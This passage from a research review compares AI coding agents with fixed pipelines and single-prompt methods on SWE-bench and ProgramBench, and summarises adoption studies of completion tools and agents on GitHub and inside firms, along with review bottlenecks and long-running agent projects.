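| How GPT-4 Turbo worked | Tasks solved | Average cost of a solved task |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, from files that a search program picked | 2.67% | $0.13 |
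| Agent with an ordinary command line | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| Agent with SWE-agent's own commands | 18.00% | $1.67 |

Adding the loop quadrupled the score from 2.67%, and better commands raised it another seven percentage points, to 18%. SWE-agent's editing command checks the syntax of each change and rejects invalid ones. Without that command the score fell to 10.3%, so some of the agent's advantage came from making fewer clerical mistakes. The single-reply method also had only one attempt and often had the wrong files, so the gap between 2.67% and 18% overstates how much the model gains from choosing its own steps.

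### A fixed pipeline

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, doubted that the model needed to choose its own steps. They thought that the agents of the time misused tools, struggled to choose among the many possible actions and let early mistakes spoil later steps. Their program always goes through the same three phases.

1. Locate. The model reads the issue and a tree of file names, and lists the files that look suspicious. A text search adds others. The model then sees the names of the classes and functions in those files, picks some, reads their code and narrows it down to the places to edit.
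2. Repair. The model writes several candidate patches for those places.
3. Check. The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. The program runs one of these and the project's existing tests on the candidates, ranks them and submits the best.

For the web shop's voucher bug, the pipeline would narrow the project down to the basket function, write several new versions of it and submit the one that did best in the tests. If a version failed the gift card test, the program could reject it, but the model would never see the error message.

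The first version of Agentless solved 27.33% of SWE-bench Lite at an average of $0.34 an issue. A later version solved 32%, more than any open-source agent at the time, at $0.70 an issue. OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of its GPT-4o and o1 models. However, Xia and colleagues found that 4.3% of the benchmark's issues contained the exact fix and 10% left out information the model needed.

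Agentless doesn't fit well on either side of the tool AI debate. No person makes decisions while it runs, but the model has no agency because programmers fixed the order of the steps in advance. It is closer to the software in Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, which acts without consulting anyone.

### The whole repository in one prompt

*Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) simplified the process further by putting as much of the project as possible into a single prompt. An agent has to search because it can't read the whole project at once, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in two million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word).

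At first, the project fitted in the prompt in only 21% of the tasks. Removing comments, tests and other less useful material raised that share to 85%. For the rest, the model ranked the files by relevance, judging from their names, and the program left out the least relevant ones. The prompt told the model to repeat the relevant code, reason step by step and then write the fix. Without the reasoning, the score in a sample of 100 tasks fell from 32% to 9%.

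On SWE-bench Verified, this method solved 38% of the tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper's abstract compares this with 32% for "carefully tuned agent scaffolds", but that score is from Agentless, which isn't an agent. OpenHands, the agent in the comparison, solved 18.8% with the same model. A well-adapted agent would probably have solved more, because adjusting Agentless to Gemini raised its score from 11% to 32%, and Jiang and colleagues didn't adjust OpenHands. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the single prompt solved 50.8%, Agentless 47.8% and OpenHands 46.4%.

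The method also relied on running code. The model wrote eight patches for each task. As in Agentless, the program then ran tests to weed out bad candidates and submitted the patch that came up most often. In samples of 100 tasks without this selection, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51%, so testing may have mattered less for the stronger model. The single prompt cost about $2.60 a task, compared with $0.87 for OpenHands and $0.25 for Agentless.

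### When agents pulled ahead

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also report SWE-bench Verified scores for some of the same models. Together with Jiang and colleagues' results, these scores show roughly when agents began to outscore systems without an agent loop.

| Model | Without choosing its own steps | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
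| GPT-4o | 36.2% (Agentless) | 30.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% (single prompt) | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 50.8% (pipeline like Agentless) | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6% (Gemini finds the files, Claude writes the fix) | 52.8% to 66.4%, depending on the harness |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% (single prompt) | 46.4% in OpenHands, 60.3% in Google's own harness |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the turning point. Even mini-SWE-agent, a harness that offers little more than a command line, got better results with it than any fixed method did. Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro depend on the agent, though Google may have tested a later version of the model than Jiang and colleagues did.

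The comparison favors the fixed methods, which generated eight patches per task, or 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used tests to choose among them, while the agents mostly had one attempt. With equal numbers of attempts, the fixed methods may never have been ahead. Even if the fixed method using Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked a correct patch whenever one of the eight was correct, it would have solved 59.2% of tasks, which is still below the best agent.

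By mid-2025, leading agents solved more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified, according to *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025). Yang and colleagues' own Kimi-Dev, the best fixed pipeline they list, reached 60.4%.

### Free search and test results

An agent can decide what to look at next, and it can read the results of running its code and revise its work. The model in Agentless can do neither, so comparing Agentless with an agent doesn't show which ability matters more.

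In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of running code by keeping the agent loop and taking away only the ability to run the project's code. Agents could still search, read and edit files freely. The study tested three agents, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and Verified.

Preventing the agents from running code barely changed how many tasks they solved. In one comparison, Claude Code solved 63% of the tasks without running code and 64% with it, and took about half the time and less than half the tokens when it couldn't run code. The average gap across the two commercial agents was 1.25 percentage points, which chance could easily explain, though 200 tasks are too few to rule out a true benefit of a few points.

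The agents' own tests help explain the result. In more than half of cases, the commercial agents made a single edit whether or not they could run code. When they failed, their patch had nearly always passed the tests they chose to run, so they had no reason to revise it. *ExecCritic* (2026) supports this explanation with a repair agent that solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without test feedback. With tests from an equally weak model, it solved only 57.3%, because wrong tests misled it. Tests from a stronger model raised the score to 65.3%. When the researchers trained one copy of the model to write tests and another to use them, the pair solved 72.6%, though some of that gain came from better repairs.

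Yang and colleagues' records of Kimi-Dev working as an agent suggest a larger benefit. Over three runs of 500 tasks, its first complete fix was right in 605 cases, or 40%. After running tests and reconsidering its work, it solved another 113, bringing the total to 48%. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. An agent that expects to test its work can start with a rough draft, whereas Lin and colleagues told theirs in advance not to run tests, which may have made it more careful. Some of the eight-point gain may also have come from the model reconsidering its work rather than from the tests.

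Being able to search freely seems to matter more than seeing test results. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested only the first step of a repair, finding the files to change. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 105 issues, most of which had been fixed by changing several files. They scored its lists of files from 0 to 1, deducting for missing files and wrong ones.

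| How Claude Haiku 4.5 looked for the files | Score | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|
| From the issue text alone | 0.199 | 1,000 |
| Agentless's fixed steps for finding files | 0.395 | 4,000 |
| Free search over many turns, with Python as the only tool | 0.677 | 650,000 |
| Free search with purpose-built tools | 0.695 | 850,000 |

Free search found far more of the right files than the fixed steps but used more than 160 times as many tokens. The extra computation doesn't fully explain the improvement, because another published method used 1.37 million tokens per issue and scored only 0.540. Adding structure, such as specialist agents for different parts of the project, didn't help. The researchers didn't check whether better lists of files led to more working fixes.

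A model needs less searching if its training data covered the project well. Given only the issue text, Haiku did two to three times as well on Ansible, a very popular program for managing servers, as on the two less famous projects. SWE-bench uses only popular projects, so it may understate how much search would help with a private codebase like the web shop's.

Giving a model the right files isn't always a substitute for the agent loop. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few recent single-reply results. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano solved 31 of 100 tasks as an agent. It solved none when it had to answer in one reply, from a 64,000-token prompt that included every file it needed to change. Another small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved 7%.

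Many of the patches failed because they had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist, so this result is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks. Jiang and colleagues avoided most of these errors by having the model quote the code it was replacing. They also used much stronger models, gave them eight attempts and told them to reason first. A fair single-reply test needs at least a reliable format for the edits, and nobody seems to have published such a test with a leading model from 2026.

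### Ability or training

Agents may have overtaken fixed pipelines because models fix bugs better when they choose their own steps, or because AI companies began training them to work that way. Results for DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model from May 2025, suggest that training matters a great deal. In a pipeline with 40 patches and 40 tests per task, the model solved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified, according to Yang and colleagues, but as an agent in a minimal harness it solved only 30.3% of Raju and colleagues' sample.

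Extra attempts explain part of that difference. Kimi-Dev's pipeline scored about 12 points higher with 40 patches and 40 tests than with one of each. If R1 gained as much from extra attempts, it would have solved about 45% with a single attempt in the pipeline, still well above its score as an agent. A few months later, DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 66% as an agent. A model can evidently be good at finding and fixing bugs but bad at running its own agent loop, and a newer model from the same company can close that gap.

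In the Kimi-Dev paper, Yang and colleagues argue that training a model for a pipeline helps prepare it to work as an agent, because both involve finding the right file, editing code and writing tests. Training for a pipeline is also easier, because a single reply either passes the tests or doesn't, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before there is any feedback on whether they helped.

The researchers began with a general model, Qwen2.5-72B, and trained it on about 150 billion tokens, mostly from GitHub issues and code changes. They then had it practise writing fixes and tests, and rewarded it based on the results of running the code. Finally, they trained it on 5,016 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent. After the first two stages (the pipeline training), the model needed only about a fiftieth as much agent data to match the original Qwen model's best result.

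Kimi-Dev is relevant to Gwern's claim that models become more intelligent by acting. During its practice, it learned from real test results without choosing its own steps. So it seems to have learned a lot from the feedback even without agency, and the resulting skills were useful in systems with and without an agent loop.

Training effort explains only part of the difference. With one patch and one test, the pipeline solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 48.6% in a single attempt, although the researchers had put far more effort into training the model for the pipeline. The agent's attempts were also more varied. At least one of ten was correct for 74.0% of the tasks, whereas the pipeline took 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. Letting the model choose its own steps therefore seems to give a real but moderate advantage. The evidence is imperfect because some of the early training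 data also imitated agents, and the 5,016 records came from a stronger model.

### Longer tasks

SWE-bench Verified has become less useful for measuring progress. *Agentic Software Engineering* reports that OpenAI warned that the benchmark's tasks were increasingly appearing in training data and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to Fattha and colleagues, 86% of the newer benchmark's public tasks involve changes to more than one file, compared with 14% in SWE-bench Verified.

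*ChainSWE* (July 2026) listed agent scores on SWE-bench Pro of 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No one appears to have published single-reply or fixed-pipeline scores for these models. The agent scores also depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only about 34% of the tasks when Hu and colleagues tested it on 300 of them with its reasoning mode turned off.

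Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness with many more tools. Both are agents, so the results show what a more elaborate harness adds, not what the loop itself adds. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest. It was only 0.6 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although some weaker DeepSeek models benefited more. Hu and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained newer models specifically on this kind of bug repair, which would make them less dependent on the harness.

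Comparisons that change only the harness are less common than they should be. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* found 226 published experiments that compared harnesses. In 115 of them, at least one comparison changed the model along with the harness, and 35 never varied the harness by itself.

Elaborate harnesses had the opposite effect on *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a much harder benchmark. A model receives a working program and its manual, but no source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to SQLite, a widely used database. The model can run the original any number of times, but has no access to the internet or the tests.

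None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested in May 2026 fully completed any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Hu and colleagues used a score that gives credit for partly working programs. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 52.3 in Claude Code's harness, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 and 52.8. Weaker models didn't consistently benefit from an elaborate harness on these tasks.

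Part of the benefit came from testing the original program more effectively. When Qwen3.7-Max tried to rebuild jq, a tool for processing data, in mini-SWE-agent, it ran the original 133 times but passed only 25% of the tests. In a harness with better tools and specialist helpers, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. When it rebuilt a calendar program, it ran the original 3 times in mini-SWE-agent and 45 times in the other harness, and its score rose from 62% to 75%.

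ProgramBench has no single-reply baseline either, and its design would put one at a disadvantage. The manual doesn't describe everything the program does, so the model has to experiment, and the best next experiment often depends on the last result. More training can't give a single reply information that can only be learned by running the program. A fixed pipeline could run a preset list of experiments, but the jq and calendar examples suggest that the number needed varies a lot between programs.

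A person could still run the experiments for the model and report the results, as Karnofsky proposed for tools that need more data. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls per task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475. If a developer copied one command and its result each minute, a task would take about an hour and a half with Opus and nearly eight hours with Sonnet, and the finished program would probably still fail some of the tests.

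## Adoption studies comparing completion tools with agents

Benchmarks test the tools without developers using them, and few of the controlled studies followed anyone for longer than a task or two. Economists have therefore turned to records of ordinary work, comparing what developers produced before and after they started using a completion tool or an agent. These adoption studies cover far more people than any trial, but the developers or their employers chose the tools, so something other than the tool may explain a rise in output.

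### Three kinds of tool on GitHub

The May 2026 study by Demirer and colleagues bears most directly on agency because it measures completion tools, interactive agents and autonomous agents in much the same way. It combines public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's confidential data on who used Copilot.

The researchers first had to work out when each developer adopted a tool. For completion, they took people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only completion. For interactive agents, they used the first time someone ran Copilot's agent mode or committed a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts. Autonomous agents are easier to spot because they open pull requests themselves. Copilot's agent does so from its own account, and Codex's branch names begin with "codex/".

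They then matched each adopter with a developer from exactly one year earlier who showed no sign of using any of these tools and had made a similar number of commits in the previous 11 weeks. Someone who adopted an agent in June 2025, for example, was compared with someone working in June 2024. They used the earlier year because a developer in 2025 with no visible AI use might have been using it privately, which would have hidden part of the effect. The match also had to have opened a pull request on the same date or in the same week. People often try new tools when they are busy, and without this condition the busy spell would look like a benefit of the tool.

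Activity jumped in the first weeks after adoption, while people experimented, so the researchers prefer their estimates for weeks 21 to 30.

| Change in weeks 21–30 | Completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
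| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

The last column counts only what the autonomous agents produced, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. Adding up each row gives the paper's main figures of about 180% more commits and 30% more releases.

All of these are averages of each developer's own percentage change, so the least active developers count as much as the most active. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Among adopters of interactive agents, the least active quarter had averaged 0.4 commits a week and increased them by 217%, while the most active quarter increased theirs by 62%. In a separate calculation, the rise for the busiest tenth was only 12%, and the tenth who had released most often didn't release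 any more than before.

The measure of releases is also indirect. For each week, the researchers took the projects a developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks and counted how many put out a release, no matter who made it. A developer who contributes to more projects will score higher even if no project puts out releases more often. Users of interactive agents worked on 26% more projects, which could account for much of their 20% rise in releases.

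### The pass-through model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which software passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage after the first combines what arrives from the stage before with work that people do there, such as reviewing. If *A* times as much arrives and people do the same amount of work as before, the stage's output grows by a factor of

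*G* = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The weight *θ* is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when 1% more code arrives. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, describes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human work. If *σ* is near zero, the scarcer of the two limits output. If it is 1 or more, enough code can make up for any shortage of reviewers.

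The researchers estimate that *σ* is 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. With a weight of 0.5, doubling the input gives

*G* = (0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

So twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%. With unlimited code, *A*⁻³ falls to zero, and

*G* = 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

In the web shop, this would mean that an agent producing unlimited pull requests could raise the number merged by at most 26% if the colleague who reviews them has no more time than before.

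The weight of 0.5 is only an illustration. A weight of 0.75 fits the completion figures best, and it raises the limit for a single stage to 59%. But there are five steps between lines of code and a release, and each reduces the gain. With the formula applied five times, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. According to this model, no completion tool could do much better than Copilot did in 2022, however good its suggestions were.

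The researchers also used the fitted model to predict the effect interactive agents would have had if they, too, had increased only the number of lines of code.

| Stage | Completion, measured | Completion, model | Interactive agents, measured | Interactive agents, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
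| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

Interactive agents exceeded the prediction at every stage, and by a wide margin at the middle stages. This is the study's best evidence that agency mattered, because agents also help with the stages after writing code, unlike completion tools. The study draws the same conclusion from autonomous agents, which increased the number of pull requests far more than the model predicted.

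The model's exact numbers are uncertain because it fits two adjustable parameters to only five results and assumes that both parameters are the same at every stage. It also holds people's work at the later stages fixed, although a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing. The authors call this assumption a significant simplification.

The starting figure for completion is a bigger problem, because completion saved people relatively little typing and is unlikely to have more than tripled the code they produced. The researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI, Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run) and GitHub Pro (a paid subscription). Lines of code rose by 183% after people adopted Docker and by 179% after they subscribed to GitHub Pro, though the second estimate is very imprecise. Most of completion's 228% may therefore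 have nothing to do with AI. If so, less was lost between writing code and releasing it than the model suggests, and the bottleneck is less severe than an elasticity of 0.25 implies.

### How much of the gap is due to agency

Interactive agents increased the number of commits three times as much as completion did, but the two groups of developers used their tools three years apart. Copilot's completion ran on a 2022 model throughout the period studied, while the agents ran on models from 2025.

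Demirer and colleagues followed people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release, and their results show how much the model can matter. The tool's effect fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's newest large models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The first users of completion, whose model didn't change, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the growing gains came mainly from better models rather than practice. They also cite *Returns to Intelligence* (2026), in which Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi found that people sent Cursor's agent 44% more messages per week after the model releases of late 2025, mostly for complex tasks.

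So a better model can add a great deal without any change in the kind of tool. But a chat assistant might not have gained as much from Opus 4.5, because reliability matters more when a model has to take many steps in a row. The study can't show how much of the 109% came from the model and how much from the agency, and part of it probably came from combining the two.

Differences in how active the developers were before adoption explain much less of the gap in gains. Completion users had averaged about 18 commits a week and agent users 6, and less active people gain more in percentage terms. But agent users still gained more than completion users who had been about as active. Completion users who had averaged 24 commits a week gained 21%, while agent users who had averaged 21 gained 62%. Among less active developers, completion users with about 3 commits a week gained 26%, and agent users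 with about 4 gained 79%.

The two kinds of tool look closer in absolute numbers, partly because the completion users were much busier to begin with. Completion added about 3.5 commits a week, Claude Code 4.1 and Copilot's agent mode 1.2.

The study doesn't measure chat, because people use chatbots on many platforms and for much besides programming. The researchers limited the completion analysis to 2022 so that chat wouldn't distort the result. Developers who took up agents in 2025 could already use both completion and chat, so the study measures their gains from that starting point. The 109% is therefore closer to the gain from adding agents to assistants than to the gain over working without AI. But nobody knows how many of these developers had been using chat, or how much they used it.

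Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a big project, and the matching may not fully correct for that. The paper used Docker and GitHub Pro to test for this. Commits were 23% higher 21 to 30 weeks after people took up Docker and 14% higher after they subscribed to GitHub Pro, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. It argues that Docker probably makes developers more productive in its own right, so 23% is the most that such timing could explain. Subtracting it still leaves a gain of 86% for interactive agents. Some of the people who took up Docker in 2025 may also have started using AI around then, which would make this test too strict.

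That reply is convincing for agents but not for completion. Subtracting 23 points from completion's 36% leaves only 13%. Adopting Docker was also followed by 22% more pull requests and 12% more releases, both higher than the 11% and 10% that followed completion. On this evidence, completion may not have raised releases. The randomized trials are a better guide to completion because they avoid this problem, and they did find more pull requests.

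The products also differ a lot among themselves.

| Interactive use of | Commits | Releases | 95% interval for releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +199% | +29% | 17% to 41% |
| OpenAI Codex | +94% | +0.2% | −8% to 9% |
| GitHub Copilot's agent mode | +43% | +1.3% | −15% to 17% |

Copilot's agent mode showed a gain of 43%, compared with 36% for the completion tool that the same company sold three years earlier. The difference is well within the margin of error, even though agent mode also had a much better model. If agency were the main cause of the gains, agent mode should have clearly outdone completion.

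The authors say they can't tell whether Claude Code was a better tool or attracted better programmers. It runs in the command line, so its users may be more sophisticated and likely to benefit more from any tool. How the researchers chose the groups may also have widened the gap. They excluded from the agent mode group anyone who had ever used GitHub's autonomous agent, which probably removed the keenest users. The Claude Code group included only people who had saved an instruction file, which someone who tried the tool once might not do.

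AI-written code can also be wordy, which would inflate the number of lines. Demirer and colleagues point out that wordiness doesn't affect the number of commits or pull requests. To check whether developers were splitting the same work into more commits, they looked at the average number of lines per commit, which didn't fall. But wordier code could keep that average up even if each commit achieved less, which weakens the check.

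### What the study can say about autonomy

The estimates for autonomous agents rest on a strong assumption, so they are an uncertain measure of what autonomy added. Most people who adopted Codex or GitHub's autonomous agent also began using interactive agents much more. To separate the two effects, the researchers credited autonomous agents with the commits in pull requests those agents opened, and interactive agents with any rise in the developer's other commits.

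Suppose the web shop's developer gives the voucher bug to Codex and uses the hour this saves to build a new checkout page by hand. Her extra commits that day come from leaving an agent unattended, but the study would count them as an effect of interactive agents. This could matter a lot, because adopters of autonomous agents account for about four-fifths of the cases behind the 109%. On the other hand, the pull request figure for autonomous agents includes requests that nobody merged.

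Releases are even harder to divide between interactive and autonomous agents. The study attributes no releases to autonomous agents because they can't publish one themselves, but people can release work that agents did. Releases rose 38% after developers adopted GitHub's autonomous agent. Those adopters make up half of the developers behind the 20% rise that the study attributes to interactive agents, so some of that rise probably came from agents working alone.

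### New apps without new users

Because a release is only useful if somebody uses it, Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four online stores. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps fell for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, but that growth began before agents were common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase.

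Total use of the new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the stores. Over 2025, the share of new iPhone and iPad apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or more apps may be competing for the same amount of attention, and the study's evidence isn't enough to tell which.

Store figures also miss programs built for one office or one household, which agents might make much more common. Such programs may be worth building even if they never appear in a store. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and its GitHub data cover only public projects. GitHub's internal records show that the researchers' method detected just 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025. The rest used it only on private projects.

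### Review as a bottleneck inside companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied work at private companies. Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and covered about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison is valid if the early adopters would have developed like the other firms had they not adopted the tools. That is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others.

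| Change after a firm adopted | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three increases were statistically significant for agents, but for assistants only the increase in commits was. As before, agents did better by a factor of two or more, but they also arrived later and ran on better models.

To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the issues that teams closed, which happens once the code is in use, and tracked the completion of whole projects or features. Neither rose significantly with assistants or agents. For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12%, so at most about half of the 23% gain in pull requests reached finished work. To check whether teams were closing fewer but larger issues, the researchers trained a program to predict how long each issue would take an engineer.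 The average predicted time didn't change.

The extra code seems to have been held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. Review therefore slowed because there was more code to check and more of it needed fixing. In the pass-through model, agents increased the amount of code reaching review but also made each piece harder to use.

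Firms that build agents describe the same shift. In a June 2026 talk reported in an O'Reilly article, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said that verification, code review and security now slow her team down, while writing code and tests rarely does. The article also cites CircleCI's records of 28 million automated build and test runs, which show a great deal of activity on separate branches but flat or declining activity on the main branch.

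Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 public projects before and after they began working with agents, and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, so agents may not have been the cause. But some of those 228 may have used AI without leaving a trace, in which case the comparison would understate its effect. The pattern may differ from the one in firms, where review slowed down, because public projects have no managers to insist on careful review.

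The clearest change Awan links to agents is that pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Developers also tested slightly more and showed no sign of putting less effort into coding. Longer descriptions and more testing could make review easier, though they also give the reviewer more to read.

A review bottleneck especially limits the value of autonomy. If a colleague can check only five pull requests a day, it makes little difference whether the developer produced them with chat, an interactive agent or ten agents running overnight. To get more out of autonomous agents, a company has to produce code that needs less checking, have AI do some of the checking, or check less. Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to ease if future tools take on more of the review and integration.

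### Adding agents where people already had AI

Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers the first four months. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The engineers already had Copilot's completion, chat and agent mode in their editors, so the study measures what the newer command-line agents added to those tools.

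The researchers studied engineers who used either tool in the first full week of January. They predicted how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, based on colleagues who never used them. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found no effect, which suggests that the adopters weren't already pulling ahead.

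Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks of the same engineer's work. Compared with weeks when they didn't use the tools, engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used them on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more. The researchers treat this only as an association, because engineers may use agents most in weeks when the work suits agents.

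These engineers could already use an agent in the editor, so the 24% doesn't measure the value of having an agent over having none. Greater autonomy may explain part of it. One senior developer said that a coding task often needed five to ten clarifying prompts and that each round took 10–15 minutes, but added, "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task". The command-line tools may also have had better models or a better harness, and the study doesn't separate these effects.

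Popularity was a poor guide to usefulness. Engineers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI if many colleagues in the same part of the company already used it. Engineers who had used Copilot in the editor were more likely to try the CLI than those who hadn't, but their odds of continuing to use it were 12–15% lower, perhaps because the older tools were good enough.

The Microsoft results also cast doubt on any ranking of products. Copilot CLI was associated with 25% more merged pull requests in the weeks when people used it, and Claude Code with 11% more. On GitHub, Claude Code had shown a much larger effect than Copilot's agent mode. Copilot CLI and agent mode are different products, but the reversal fits the suggestion that Claude Code's large effect on GitHub was due in large part to who its users were.

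### Whether the gains last

Studies of Cursor have found both large gains and short-lived ones. Sarkar's *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2026) studied Cursor's agent, and Demirer and colleagues count it among the studies that report productivity gains of 35–40%. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He and colleagues, 2026) found that open-source projects sped up at first after adopting Cursor, but their code became more complex in the long term. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, the gain in commits and lines of code faded in the second month and was gone by the third.

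Working on the more complex code may have slowed people down in later months, offsetting some of the early gain in speed. If so, a study that ends after a few weeks will overstate the benefit, and a count of commits or pull requests won't show the added complexity.

At Microsoft the gain didn't clearly fade. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the 2026 tools were better than Cursor was in 2024 and 2025. They also note that a project's average can fall as less enthusiastic people start using a tool, even if the first users still gain as much as before. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens when a team has to maintain several years of code that agents wrote.

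### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Whose output it measures | Result with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Individual adopters, on public projects | 65% more pull requests, 20% more releases |
| Chen and Stratton | Firms that adopted, including staff who didn't use the tools | 23% more pull requests, no significant rise in finished work |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early adopters at Microsoft who already had AI in their editors | 24% more merged pull requests |

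Much of the gap between the first two studies could come from counting different people. A firm can buy a tool that many of its engineers rarely open. In an earlier analysis for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption from the start of its business licence for Copilot or Cursor. If half the engineers at a firm use agents and the firm's pull requests rise by 23%, each user must be producing about 46% more, which is much closer to the 65% on GitHub.

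How the figures are averaged also matters. The GitHub figure gives the same weight to a hobbyist with one pull request a month as to a professional with ten a week, while the Microsoft figure is based on the total number of pull requests its engineers merged. When Demirer and colleagues grouped developers by how many pull requests they had been making, the busiest tenth gained 9% and the next tenth 26%. Microsoft's engineers are probably more like these two groups than like the average GitHub user, and their 24% falls between the two groups' gains.

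Agents' code may also be easier to merge in public projects. Someone working alone can merge it without asking anyone, but a company engineer usually has to wait for a reviewer. Microsoft's engineers had less to gain from another agent because they already had one.

People who adopt a tool early tend to expect to benefit from it. METR's second trial lost many such people, so it probably understates the benefit to a typical developer, while the GitHub study probably overstates it. A company deciding whether to give agents to all its engineers would do better to plan around the Jellyfish figures, which include people who never open the tool.

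## Case reports of software built by long-running agents

Adoption studies average over ordinary work, so they could miss the rare large project that nobody would have attempted without agents. Three reports from 2026 describe projects like this, in which many agents worked for days at a time. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini had them write a compiler. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner had them translate a large program into another programming language. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin had them build a web browser. Carlini and Sumner work for Anthropic and Lin works for Cursor. Both companies sell coding agents, so it matters that outsiders have checked some of the results.

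| | Compiler | Translation of Bun | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published or carried out | February 2026 | May 2026 | January 2026 |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 64 | About 2,000 at the peak |
| Running time | Two weeks | 11 days | About a week for the longest run |
| Code produced | 100,000 lines | About 1 million lines | Over 1 million lines |
| Cost of using the models | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | Not published |

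### A C compiler

A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a C compiler without internet access. It can compile the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It also passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

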